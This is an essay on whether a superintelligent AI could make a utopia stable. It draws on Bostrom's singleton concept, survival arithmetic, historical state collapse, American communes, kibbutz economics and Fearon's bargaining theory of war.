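# Whether a superintelligence could make a utopia stable

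## What would it mean for a utopia to be stable?

Philosophers have described ideal societies since ancient Greece. Critics have answered that no such society would last, because real people quarrel, reason badly and want different things. A superintelligent AI, more capable than any human ruler, might be able to keep one going despite these failings. To judge whether it could, we need to define "stable", because people who call a society stable may mean several different things.

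### Superintelligence, singleton, utopia

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Such an AI could presumably mediate and persuade better than any diplomat. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. His definition doesn't specify a superintelligence's goals. An AI is "aligned" if it pursues the goals its designers or users intended, and people who hope for an AI-run utopia usually assume the AI will be aligned.

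In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can block any internal or external threat to its position, and it controls the major features of its territory, including taxation. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could overpower. It need not run people's lives. Bostrom imagined a machine that enforced a few background conditions, such as security, and left people to pursue their own aims, so that they would hardly notice it from day to day.

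"Utopia" is harder to define. The word plays on the Greek for "no place" and "good place", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato’s Ethics and Politics in The Republic*. Critics of Plato argue that his city is a no-place because human beings are psychologically unable to create and sustain it, and that a society that cannot exist is not one that ought to exist. In *Technocracy and Organization*, Roberts starts from a broad definition by Ruth Levitas, a scholar of utopias, of utopia as the expression of a desire for a better way of living. Roberts finds this too loose, since ordinary reformers have the same desire. He adds a condition from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, that utopians believe in a final state with nothing left to correct.

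What stability would require depends on how we define utopia. If a utopia is a society with nothing left to correct, any change would make it worse, so a stable utopia could not change at all. A more modest definition is a society as good as anyone can make it for the people who live in it. Such a society could change a great deal and remain a utopia.

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, describes a modern utopia in which people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and no longer need to work. Hammerton (2024), in his review, says the book's premise is that humanity has already come through the technological, moral and political challenges of advanced AI. On this reading, the book assumes stability from the start.

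### How the classical utopias dealt with disagreement

Older writers could not assume that a utopia would be stable, and they wrote about the problem at length. In the *Republic*, Plato has Socrates describe a city ruled by philosophers. To prevent disagreement, its founders send everyone over ten years old out into the country and raise the remaining children under the new laws, away from their parents' habits. The guardians own almost nothing, because Socrates holds that all political change begins with division among the rulers.

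Even so, Plato did not expect the city to last for ever. Its rulers must time births correctly, and one day they will miscalculate. Children born at the wrong time grow into guardians who neglect education, their successors quarrel over money and land, and eventually the ruling class divides up the property and enslaves the people it used to protect. Plato thought the calculation was too hard for human minds, which is the sort of weakness a superintelligence might repair. Scholars dispute how seriously he meant the scheme. *Utopianism and Plato's Republic* (Kippes, 2025) contrasts a traditional reading, which takes the city as a real proposal, with an ironic one, which takes it as a warning.

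Thomas More's *Utopia*, the sixteenth-century book that gave the genre its name, describes a society that lets citizens disagree about religion within limits. The fictional traveller Raphael reports that its founder, Utopus, conquered the island easily because its religious parties would not fight side by side. To keep the peace, Utopus then made a law that lets people hold any faith and argue for it mildly, but punishes abuse or violence with banishment or slavery. Raphael saw a new convert to Christianity exiled for telling his neighbours they were damned. People who deny providence or an afterlife are not punished, but they cannot hold office. Priests teach children useful opinions while they are young enough to keep them for life.

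More's *Utopia* describes a state that allows less freedom in politics than in religion. Consulting about affairs of state outside the councils carries the death penalty. The council may not debate a proposal on the day it is made, so that nobody clings to a hasty first opinion out of pride. Raphael concludes that the state will probably last, because its people have rooted out ambition and faction, and internal conflict alone has ruined many states that otherwise seemed secure. The narrator says he cannot agree with everything Raphael has said.

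Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, from the 1620s, comes closest to government by superior intelligence. On Roberts's account, the island of Bensalem is ruled from Salomon's House, a college of scientific research. The islanders are prosperous, and one boasts of the nation's chaste minds. Roberts objects that technological utopians in this tradition assume a shared idea of the good, so that every dispute becomes a technical problem. Value pluralists reject this assumption, holding that there are many ultimate values and that no single ranking settles every conflict between them.

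### Peace, constitution and quality of life

A society is stable in some respect if a specified feature of it is very likely to persist for a specified time despite disturbances. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use much the same definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), which studies whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years. They assume only AI of roughly human level, so the case for very durable institutions does not depend on superintelligence. They add that a feature can be stable against some disturbances and vulnerable to others. For example, a constitution might survive invasion, plague and conspiracy but still be overturned by a vote.

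At least three features of a utopia matter: peace among the inhabitants, the constitution (the rules about who decides what) and the quality of people's lives. One can last while another fails. The United States constitution survived the civil war of 1861 to 1865. After the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975, Spanish politicians replaced the basic laws of his regime with a democratic constitution within three years and without a civil war.

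Quality of life can decline while peace and the constitution both hold, so an argument that peace would last does not show that a utopia would. Bostrom points out that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, rivals overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can copy better-run neighbours. A singleton has no neighbours, so it could keep perfect order under an unchanged constitution while life inside it grew steadily worse. Complete stagnation would even make order easier to keep, which is one reason Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could be stable for millions of years.

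### Force and acceptance

A social order can be stable by force, because the people who want to change it can't, or by acceptance, because the people who could change it don't want to. Bostrom describes singletons of both kinds. He suggests that one might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. Another might form without conquest if all sufficiently advanced cultures come to accept the same values. He also sketches a mixed case, in which a moral code tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, the rest have a selfish reason to join.

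Most existing orders also rest on a mixture of acceptance and submission. We can roughly estimate the proportions by asking what would happen if all enforcement stopped for a year. An order that people accept would mostly carry on, while one they merely submit to would soon collapse. This test fails when rulers have shaped people's wishes, whether by mind control or by the milder methods of Plato's founders and More's priests, because those people would carry on as well. Their acceptance may be durable, but whether it is worth having is a separate, moral question.

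Stability by force depends on the enforcer staying strong, competent and faithful to its purpose, while stability by acceptance depends on people continuing to accept the utopia, and each new generation may reject it.

### Recovery and luck

A society may last a long time because it recovers from shocks, or because none has come. Isolated Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns for a time, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. *AGI and Lock-in* lists this as an example of outside influence. The policy had looked stable only until a well-armed outsider appeared. In More's *Utopia*, the Utopians twice lost great numbers to plague, and they refilled their towns by calling people home from their colonies. That is a stronger kind of stability, because a mechanism restores the society after a shock, but an observer who never sees a shock cannot tell the two kinds apart.

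### The arithmetic of duration

Suppose a society has the same risk *h* of breaking down each year, whatever happened in the years before. Its chance of surviving one year is 1 − *h*, and its chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
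| 1 in 9,500 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Solving the formula for *h* gives the yearly risk that a target allows. A 90% chance of lasting *T* years requires *h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*T*), which is close to 0.105 divided by *T* for long periods. The allowed risk is about 1 in 9,500 per year for 1,000 years, and about 1 in 9.5 million per year for a million years.

No plausible track record could show that a society's yearly risk of breakdown is low enough to give it a 90% chance of lasting another thousand years. A society with a yearly risk of 3% still has about one chance in twenty of getting through a century without a breakdown, so one such century is only weak evidence that the risk is much lower than that. In More's *Utopia*, Raphael says that the Utopians' records go back 1,760 years. If those records were real and showed no breakdown, they would rule out, by the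 same one-in-twenty standard, only yearly risks above roughly 1 in 590, which is still about sixteen times too high. Anyone confident that a society would last that long would have to rely mainly on understanding how it works.

Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution stable enough to last a few decades could use that time to make itself more stable. If the yearly risk started at 1 in 2,000 and halved every century, the society would have about a 90% chance of never breaking down.

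Uncertainty about the yearly risk also affects how likely a design is to last. Suppose observers think it equally likely that a design has a yearly risk of 1 in 100 or of 1 in 100,000. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is then about 50%, nearly all of it from the lower-risk case. It would be a mistake to average the two risks before applying the formula, which would give less than 1%. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman separate uncertainty about the risk from the risk itself by describing an institution as, for example, "50% likely to be very stable".

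### The argument in steps

The case for an AI-run utopia is Raphael's reasoning with a more capable founder. It has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Conflict among people and human irrationality are the main causes of instability. The test is historical: what has brought societies down, including those designed to be ideal?
2. A superintelligence could remove conflict and irrationality, or contain them where it could not remove them. Removal depends on several questions. Would rational agents avoid conflict? How much conflict comes from irrationality, and could an AI reduce it? What would people still fight over if nothing were scarce? Does value pluralism rule out a stable utopia? Containment, which might involve value lock-in (fixing the values of all powerful actors within a narrow range), depends on another: could an AI-run order keep itself in place for thousands of years?
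3. Therefore a superintelligence could make a utopia stable. Since containment might secure the peace and nothing more, the conclusion also needs an answer to a moral question: would a society kept peaceful by control still be a utopia? If it would not, what design would give a utopia the best chance of lasting?

Both premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because removing the main causes of breakdown may not be enough. Consider a hypothetical society with a 1 in 100 risk of breaking down each year, four-fifths of it due to conflict and irrationality. If an AI eliminated both, the yearly risk would fall to 1 in 500, and the society would have about a 14% chance of lasting a thousand years. Raising that chance to 90% would require cutting the original risk by about 99%. The AI would also add its own risk, and Bostrom warns that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization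 goes bad with it. If the order depended entirely on an AI with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, then even with perfectly peaceful citizens the society would have at most about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

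## What has brought societies down, including those designed to be ideal?

The argument for an AI-run utopia starts from the premise that societies break down mainly because of conflict and irrationality. A breakdown supports this premise if people who lived in peace and reasoned well would have avoided it. By that standard, the history of states partly supports the premise, and the history of communities founded to be ideal supports it less.

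### Why governments have not lasted

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four reasons why the governments of sovereign states have been unstable: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology, and internal rebellion. They think AI could remove all four. They don't claim the list is complete, and some cases belong under more than one heading.

Foreign intervention often means invasion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Both cases involved conflict, but a society that is at peace internally can still lose a war. If the Aztecs had been on good terms with their subjects, the Spanish might have had fewer allies, but they would still have invaded. Germany fits the premise better, because its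 leaders started the war and a more rational government might not have.

Outsiders can also unsettle a state without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, argues that Communist Party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because they could see, correctly, that people in non-totalitarian countries were richer and happier.

Leaders grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Democracies change more gradually, as each generation of voters replaces the last. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests a smaller effect, with the average dictator staying in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right. It may be that most dictators lose power for other reasons before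 they grow old, and that in the few regimes secure enough to avoid this, the leader's death is the main chance to change direction. Successions sometimes turn into power struggles, but a peaceful and rational successor can change course too.

New technology can favour new values. Agriculture led people to live close together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. The printing press helped Protestantism to spread, and Europeans later fought wars over religion. Technology can therefore lead to conflict, but here values changed before the wars began, and that change did not depend on anyone reasoning badly.

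Internal rebellion is conflict by definition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman distinguish between coups launched or tolerated by a regime's essential supporters, such as the army, and rebellions that succeed despite their resistance. Either can be rational. A general who expects a coup to succeed may be right, and people who overthrow a brutal government may be better off afterwards.

### Whether states weaken with age

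These examples show that each cause has operated at least once, but not how often states fail or at what age. Survival analysis, which researchers usually apply to patients and machines, can answer the question about age. It measures what fraction of the states that reached a given age ended soon afterwards. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues applied this method to premodern states and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off.

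*Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (Washington State University, 2023) describes a study of 324 states over five millennia, which found that states became more likely to collapse as they aged. The pattern appeared in Europe, in the early civilizations of the Americas and in China, where dynasties rarely lasted longer than about 300 years. A person's risk of dying rises much faster with age, doubling roughly every six or seven years. According to the website Resilience, the risk to states rose in both databases the team used, one of which was the Seshat collection of 291 historical polities. An earlier study of 42 empires had found instead that an empire was as likely to end in its first year as in its hundredth.

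The rise in risk with age suggests that individual states weakened over time. If states had differed only in how sturdy they were from the start, the fragile ones would have failed early, and the average risk among the survivors would have fallen. The risk may have levelled off partly because the states that survived two centuries were mostly sturdy ones.

The earlier calculations of duration assumed a yearly risk that stays constant or falls as an institution makes itself more stable. If a utopia's risk instead rises for its first two centuries, as it did for these states, observers who judge it by its first fifty years will be too optimistic.

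Survival analysis shows when states end, but not why. Scheffer and his co-authors name conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts as immediate causes, and they argue that the state's underlying resilience matters just as much. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the team, said in Washington State University's summary that droughts and catastrophes are often only triggers, and that a society's internal dynamics determine whether they bring it down. The team suggests four things that might wear down resilience: environmental degradation, increasing complexity, growing inequality and extractive institutions (through which a few people take wealth from the rest). Inequality and extraction set people's interests against one another, which fits the premise, but people in complete agreement could still exhaust their soil or build an administration too complicated to run. The team did not test which of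 the four mattered most.

The end of a state is also not always a disaster for its inhabitants. When one dynasty replaces another, farmers may notice little difference. These figures measure the survival of a constitution, in the sense used earlier, and we can learn little from them about peace or the quality of life.

### Competition among elites

Among modern theories of state breakdown, Peter Turchin's gives conflict one of the largest roles. He presented it to general readers in *End Times* (2023), building on earlier work by the sociologist Jack Goldstone. In his account, when ordinary incomes stagnate while the rich grow richer, more and more people acquire the wealth or education to expect a high position, but the number of high positions hardly changes. Some of those who miss out turn against the people in power and recruit followers among the discontented poor, as Hong Xiuquan did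 when he led the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China after repeatedly failing the civil service examinations. A government that is also short of money can't buy off such rivals or pay enough soldiers to defeat them.

Turchin's theory resembles Plato's view that political change begins with division among the rulers, but it adds an explanation of why they divide. If the theory is right, breakdown is caused mainly by conflict rather than irrationality. Each person competing for office may be acting sensibly, even though the competition ruins the state.

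The main criticism is of the evidence. Nobody counted frustrated office-seekers in medieval France or Ming China, so researchers estimate their numbers from indirect signs, such as university enrolments. Critics say that someone who can choose among many such signs, and decide when a crisis began and ended, could find a cycle in almost any country's history. In 2010 Turchin forecast that political instability in the United States would grow over the following decade. It did, but one correct forecast is weak support for a theory about thousands of years. Elite competition is a plausible cause of many breakdowns, but nobody has shown that it caused most of them.

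### American communes

Unlike most founders of states, founders of communes often meant to build an ideal society. Americans have started communes since at least 1663. The sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 nineteenth-century American communes in *Commitment and Community* (1972). She looked for practices that kept members committed, such as giving up private property and outside ties, and found that communes with stricter admission standards failed less often. She gave religion little weight, but *Where Have All the Communes Gone* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) points out that every commune in her sample that lasted 25 years or more was religious.

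Other researchers found the same advantage for religious communes. Bader, Mencken and Parker report a 1973 study by Stephan and Stephan of 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. Only 17% of the secular communes survived for ten years, compared with 63% of the religious ones. Bader, Mencken and Parker also checked which communes listed in a 1995 directory still existed in 2000. For both sets of results, the table shows the yearly risk that would produce them if the risk were constant.

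| Communes | Survived | Implied yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, 1776–1900 | 17% over 10 years | 16% |
| Religious, 1776–1900 | 63% over 10 years | 4.5% |
| Secular, 1995–2000 | 78% over 5 years | 5% |
| Religious, 1995–2000 | 86% over 5 years | 3% |

Even the lowest of these risks is about 280 times too high for a society to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, which would require a risk of about 1 in 9,500 per year.

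Religion may have helped communes survive in two ways. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge argue that members of a secular commune expect a better life now, and leave if they don't get one. Members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so disappointment in this life gives them less reason to leave. Religious doctrine also tells members whom to obey, whereas secular communes can easily break up over internal disputes. This second explanation supports the premise because, if it is right, religion helped by protecting communes from conflict.

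Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested another explanation. A commune depends on shared labour, but each member is tempted to let the others do the work. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, demanding rituals and taboos deter people who would do this, because only someone committed to the group would put up with them. Sosis and Bressler examined whether 83 nineteenth-century American communes lasted longer when they demanded more of their members. The results supported parts of the theory. More demanding religious communes tended to last longer, but more demanding secular ones did not. Perhaps believers obey a sacred rule without asking what it is for, while secular members stop obeying a rule when the reason for it looks weak.

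Shirking is a rational response to a conflict of interests. If a member receives the same share however little she works, she gains by working less. Better reasoning would not remove this temptation and might make more people aware of it.

Bader and colleagues doubt that religion has any direct effect. Most earlier researchers had simply compared religious with secular communes, without allowing for other differences between them. Bader, Mencken and Parker established what had happened to 454 modern communes, of which 85, or 19%, had disbanded within five years. For the 233 with complete information, they estimated the effect of religion while holding constant size, age, land ownership, leadership, location, income sharing, joining fees and shared meals. Religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Communes did better if they were larger, older or owned their land. Owning the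 land multiplied the odds of survival by about two and a half, and each extra year of age raised them by about 8%. (The article says that each 1% increase in membership made survival 60% more likely, but this misreads a logarithmic scale. The published coefficient implies that doubling the membership raised the odds by about 40%.)

This is weaker evidence against religion than it appears. Religion was still estimated to raise the odds of survival by nearly half, but with 233 cases the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Religious communes were also about three and a half years older on average. If they were older because religion had helped them last, holding age constant would hide part of the benefit. The paper acknowledges that religion may help indirectly. It is more persuasive on land and size, which have little to do with how well members get along.

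They also asked people from disbanded communes what had gone wrong, and describe three of the answers. A Californian community disbanded when the land it lived on was sold. People from a farm in Colorado blamed poor leadership and the lack of any procedure for resolving conflicts. Another Californian group disbanded when personal and family demands took up its key members' time. Only the Colorado farm fits the premise well, though three cases are too few to show how common each cause was.

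A commune can also fail without an open quarrel if its members gradually leave. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki found that being loved by few fellow members was the best single predictor that someone would leave. An AI that was good at mediation might prevent some of these departures, but it is harder to make people love one another than to stop them fighting.

### The kibbutz

The Israeli kibbutzim lasted longer than most American communes and involved far more people. Jewish immigrants from eastern Europe, many of them socialists, founded the first one in 1910. By 1995 there were 268, with 120,000 members. For most of the twentieth century, members pooled their income and divided it equally. The economist Ran Abramitzky asked why this arrangement survived so long, and why most kibbutzim then gave it up.

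*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) treats the kibbutz as a form of insurance. Young people join before they know how much they will be able to earn, and equal sharing protects them if it turns out to be little. Later, the most productive members are tempted to leave because they realize they would earn more outside. The property that all members own together keeps them in, because anyone who leaves loses the use of it.

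A simple model shows how much shared property a kibbutz needs. Suppose half the members turn out to have a high earning power, *H*, and half a low one, *L*. The kibbutz also owns wealth worth *K* per member. If it divides everything equally, each member receives the average income plus *K*. A high earner could get *H* outside, so she stays only if

(*H* + *L*)/2 + *K* ≥ *H*, which simplifies to *K* ≥ (*H* − *L*)/2.

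The shared wealth per member must therefore be worth at least half the difference between high and low earnings. If high earners make 100 and low earners 60, the kibbutz needs 20 per member. With only 10, an equal share is worth 90, and high earners will leave for the 100 they can earn outside. To keep them, the kibbutz must pay them 100, which leaves 80 for each low earner. In this model, equality fails because the shared wealth has shrunk or outside wages have risen, even though nobody quarrels or makes a mistake.

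Abramitzky used a financial crisis to test the model. Many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily, partly to enlarge their apartments so that children could live with their parents. In 1985 the government introduced a programme against inflation, with high interest rates and loans linked to the cost of living, and many kibbutzim suddenly had large debts. The size of these debts depended partly on when each kibbutz had borrowed. Until then kibbutzim had guaranteed one another's debts, but new regulations ended this, so each had to rely on its own wealth.

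Abramitzky studied 184 kibbutzim, about 70% of the total, and found that the richer ones stayed more equal after the crisis. He combined several measures of wealth, including credit ratings and fixed capital, into a single score. An increase of one standard deviation in this score (a typical difference between kibbutzim) raised the estimated probability of full equal sharing from about 14% to 26%. It lowered the probability of the least equal system, in which members' budgets depended largely on their own earnings, from 57% to 36%. According to census data, over 20% of members left between 1983 and 1995, and those who left were better educated and more skilled than those who stayed.

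Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology kept more equality, but differences in wealth explained more of the variation in equality, and ideology did not predict how many people left. Abramitzky measured ideology partly by how many members voted for socialist parties and whether a kibbutz belonged to the more socialist of the two main kibbutz movements.

Abramitzky attributes the losses of wealth largely to luck, which may be too generous, since some kibbutzim had borrowed to expand their industries too fast. Good management might therefore explain why other kibbutzim kept both their wealth and their equality. A review of Abramitzky's book on the kibbutz, published by the Bank of Israel, also warns against generalizing from evidence on departures that covers only 1983 to 1995. Bad borrowing decisions are the strongest grounds for blaming irrationality. A superintelligent financial adviser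 might have prevented some of them, but it could not have kept productive members from noticing that they could earn more elsewhere.

The kibbutzim survived peacefully, but most gave up full equal sharing, the principle that had made them utopian. By 2004 only about 15% still practised it, though most of the others kept part of it as a safety net.

### People who chose to join

All these communities began with only people who wanted to live in them. A utopia for everyone could not select its inhabitants, so the communities' record probably makes utopia look easier than it would be. Kibbutzim put applicants through long trial periods, according to a Stanford Magazine article on Abramitzky's work. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth* reports that they also excluded unskilled people and Israeli Jews who were not of Ashkenazi (central or eastern European) descent.

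Self-selection also makes it hard to tell what the successful communities did right. If strict communes lasted longer, their rules may have made members more committed, or may have kept uncommitted people from joining. Imposing the same rules on a whole society would help only if the rules themselves make people more committed. The two explanations are hard to separate in Sosis and Bressler's data because nobody assigned people to communes at random.

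People born into a community are closer to a random sample of the population than its founders, who chose to join. On the kibbutzim, they were less zealous than the founders and gave more weight to practical considerations when deciding whether to stay or leave. After a few generations, almost everyone in a lasting utopia would have been born into it.

In other respects small communities face harder conditions than a whole society would. They are poor and short of members, and the loss of one farm or a few key people can end them. Their members can also return to the larger society around them. A world government would not lose people to richer neighbours, although people who can't leave may resist instead. The directory that Bader, Mencken and Parker used lists only non-violent groups that let members leave, so their figures don't cover communities that hold people by force.

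### How much of the record fits the premise

None of these researchers counted failures by cause, so any estimate of the share that fits the premise is a matter of judgement. The share also isn't well defined, because causes combine. If a drought destroys a state already weakened by civil war, and the state could have survived either one alone, then preventing either would have saved it. The collapse therefore counts fully toward both causes, so the shares for all causes can add up to more than 100%.

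Conflict probably played some part in the end of most states. An AI that pacified a society would prevent coups, revolutions and struggles among elites, but it would prevent invasions only if it also pacified the invaders, as an AI ruling the whole world would. Pacification would not prevent earthquakes, droughts, exhausted land or the spread of new values through new technology, although a society at peace would often cope with them better. Quarrels seem to be a minority of the causes of decline among communes and kibbutzim. Members also left for higher wages or family reasons, and communities lost their land or ran into debt.

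Irrationality is a less convincing explanation than conflict. It may explain reckless wars and careless borrowing, but several societies weakened because people saw their situation clearly. Soviet officials compared their country with richer ones, and kibbutz members compared their budgets with wages outside. Some of the longest-lived communes depended on the promise of a reward after death, which no member could check. An AI that helped everyone reason better would prevent some breakdowns, but it might also weaken beliefs and loyalties that had kept other societies together.

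## Would rational agents avoid conflict?

Helping people reason better would do far more for stability if conflict were itself a mistake, as some participants in online debates about AI argue. War wastes resources, so two sufficiently rational agents would work out how a war between them would probably end, divide the stakes accordingly, and keep everything the fighting would have destroyed. On this view, wars happen only because at least one side misjudges its chances.

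If this is right, a superintelligence could end war by correcting people's beliefs. Political scientists who study wars between states agree that a deal both sides would prefer to fighting nearly always exists. But even perfectly rational agents may be unable to find that deal, or to trust each other to keep it.

### The deal that beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon used a simple model to show why such a deal exists. Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B does with probability 1 − *p*. Fighting costs A an amount *cA* and B *cB*, both greater than zero. On average, war is therefore worth *p* − *cA* to A and 1 − *p* − *cB* to B.

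Now suppose they agree on a split that gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers this to war if *x* > *p* − *cA*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* > 1 − *p* − *cB*, which simplifies to *x* < *p* + *cB*. Both sides therefore gain from any split in which

*p* − *cA* < *x* < *p* + *cB*.

These splits make up the bargaining range. Its width is *cA* + *cB*, the total cost of the war, so a deal is possible whenever fighting has a cost.

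In Fearon's example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. If they fight instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each of them, so both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30.

The costs in this model are relative to the value of the stakes. Two countries with little to gain from beating each other have high relative costs, even if a war would do little damage. People who care intensely about winning will count the same damage as a small cost, so the bargaining range between them will be narrow.

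Fearon makes three assumptions about the dispute. First, both sides know there is a true probability that A would win, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither side likes to gamble with the stakes, so each would like getting half for certain at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Third, the sides can divide the stakes as finely as they like, or make up the difference with money or concessions on other issues.

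Fearon also treats each side as a single decision-maker. This leaves out leaders who enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, a case he considers very important in practice. Such leaders may be rational. If a war benefits them personally, apart from anything it wins, their cost of fighting is negative, and the bargaining range can disappear even though the war is ruinous for almost everyone else.

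### Why rational agents should agree about the odds

Optimism on both sides can also eliminate the bargaining range. If each person in Fearon's example is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and $100 can't be split to give both that much. If each instead sees a 65% chance of winning, each will settle for anything above $45, so an equal split still satisfies both. With costs of $20 each, the range disappears only when their estimated chances of winning add up to 140% or more.

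Fearon argues that rational agents with the same information would not disagree. He relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two such agents should reach the same probability for any uncertain event. If their estimates differ, at least one of them must know something that the other doesn't. Robert Aumann, another game theorist, concluded from this view in 1976 that rational agents can't "agree to disagree." If their rationality and their estimates are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. If a general thinks he has a 70% chance of winning and learns that an equally competent opponent is just as confident, he should suspect that the opponent knows something he doesn't and lower his estimate. The opponent should do the same.

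Both arguments assume that the agents would have held the same beliefs before seeing any evidence. Many theorists doubt that rationality requires this. Two generals who start with different views about how far morale can make up for having fewer troops might study the same reports and still disagree.

Real leaders don't seem to revise their estimates the way Aumann's argument requires. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from an opponent's tough bargaining that it had overrated its own chances of victory. He suggested that disagreements about military strength may often arise because war is too complicated for human analysts, even when they have the same facts. A superintelligence could help by providing a forecast that both sides trusted.

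### Secrets and bluffs

Accurate forecasting would not prevent every war, because one side may have private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side lacks. In a hypothetical example, A and B dispute something worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war over it. A makes one final demand, and B must accept it or fight. War would cost A 20. It would cost B 10 if B is tough and 40 if B is weak. B knows which it is, but A knows only that B has a one in four chance of being tough.

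War is worth 30 to A, 40 to a tough B and 10 to a weak B. A can safely demand 60, because the remaining 40 is enough for either kind of B (assuming that B accepts when the two options are equally good). If A demands 90 instead, a weak B will accept and a tough B will fight. On average, this gives A

0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75.

Since 75 is more than 60, A demands 90, and war follows a quarter of the time. A knows that its demand may start a war, and it still does best by taking the risk. Fearon proves more generally that, under broad conditions, if A doesn't know B's costs and A's own costs are low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

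If A learned B's cost, it would demand 60 from a tough B and 90 from a weak one, and both would accept. This would end the war but leave the split unequal. A's average gain would rise from 75 to 82.5, while B would get the same as before, because A makes the final demand.

In other circumstances, a weak B would be worse off if A learned the truth. If B were more likely to be tough than weak, the gamble would be worth less than 60 to A, so A would demand 60 from either type, and there would be no war to prevent. A weak B would receive 40 because A could not distinguish it from a tough one. If it proved that it was weak, it would receive only 10.

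| Chance that B is tough | B's cost | A demands | Chance of war | A's average gain | Tough B gets | Weak B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Secret | 90 | 25% | 75 | 40 | 10 |
| 25% | Known | 60 or 90 | None | 82.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 75% | Secret | 60 | None | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 75% | Known | 60 or 90 | None | 67.5 | 40 | 10 |

B can't solve the problem by telling A how tough it is, because a weak B would tell A the same thing. On 21 July 1914, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to issue one whether or not it meant to fight. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

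A government can make its threats more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilizing troops. But this is convincing only if a less determined government would be afraid to do it, usually because it might lead to war.

Sometimes a side can't prove its strength without losing it. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. If it had announced that its forces were better than the Russians supposed, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it. If it had explained how it planned to win, Russia might have been able to counter the plan.

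### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets from each other may still fight because of a commitment problem. Both prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. The prospect of meeting again doesn't make the promise more believable, because the one who is shot can't retaliate.

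The same problem can arise in the dispute over $100. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. Each side can then expect $55 from a surprise attack ($75 minus the cost of $20), and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. A war would leave them with only $60 between them, so both would be better off with $50 each, but neither can trust the other to settle for that.

Shifts in power create a slower version of the problem. If A is growing stronger, it would like to promise B that it won't take advantage of its strength later. B has no reason to believe this, so it may prefer to fight while its chances are still good. Fearon points out that B may go to war even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once A is stronger. German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they expected Russia to become more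 powerful.

Concessions can shift power as well. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the islands to press for more, and their distrust may have contributed to the Winter War.

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell found that in each of these cases, peace breaks down when power is about to shift, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides would together lose by fighting. To keep the peace, the weaker side would have to promise more than it will be willing to give once it is strong.

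Powell also argues that researchers have relied too much on private information to explain war. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and by then the fighters usually know each other's strength and determination well. In the 1930s, Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned that Hitler wanted more than it would ever concede. An AI that revealed the truth about each side to the other could therefore cause some wars as well as prevent others.

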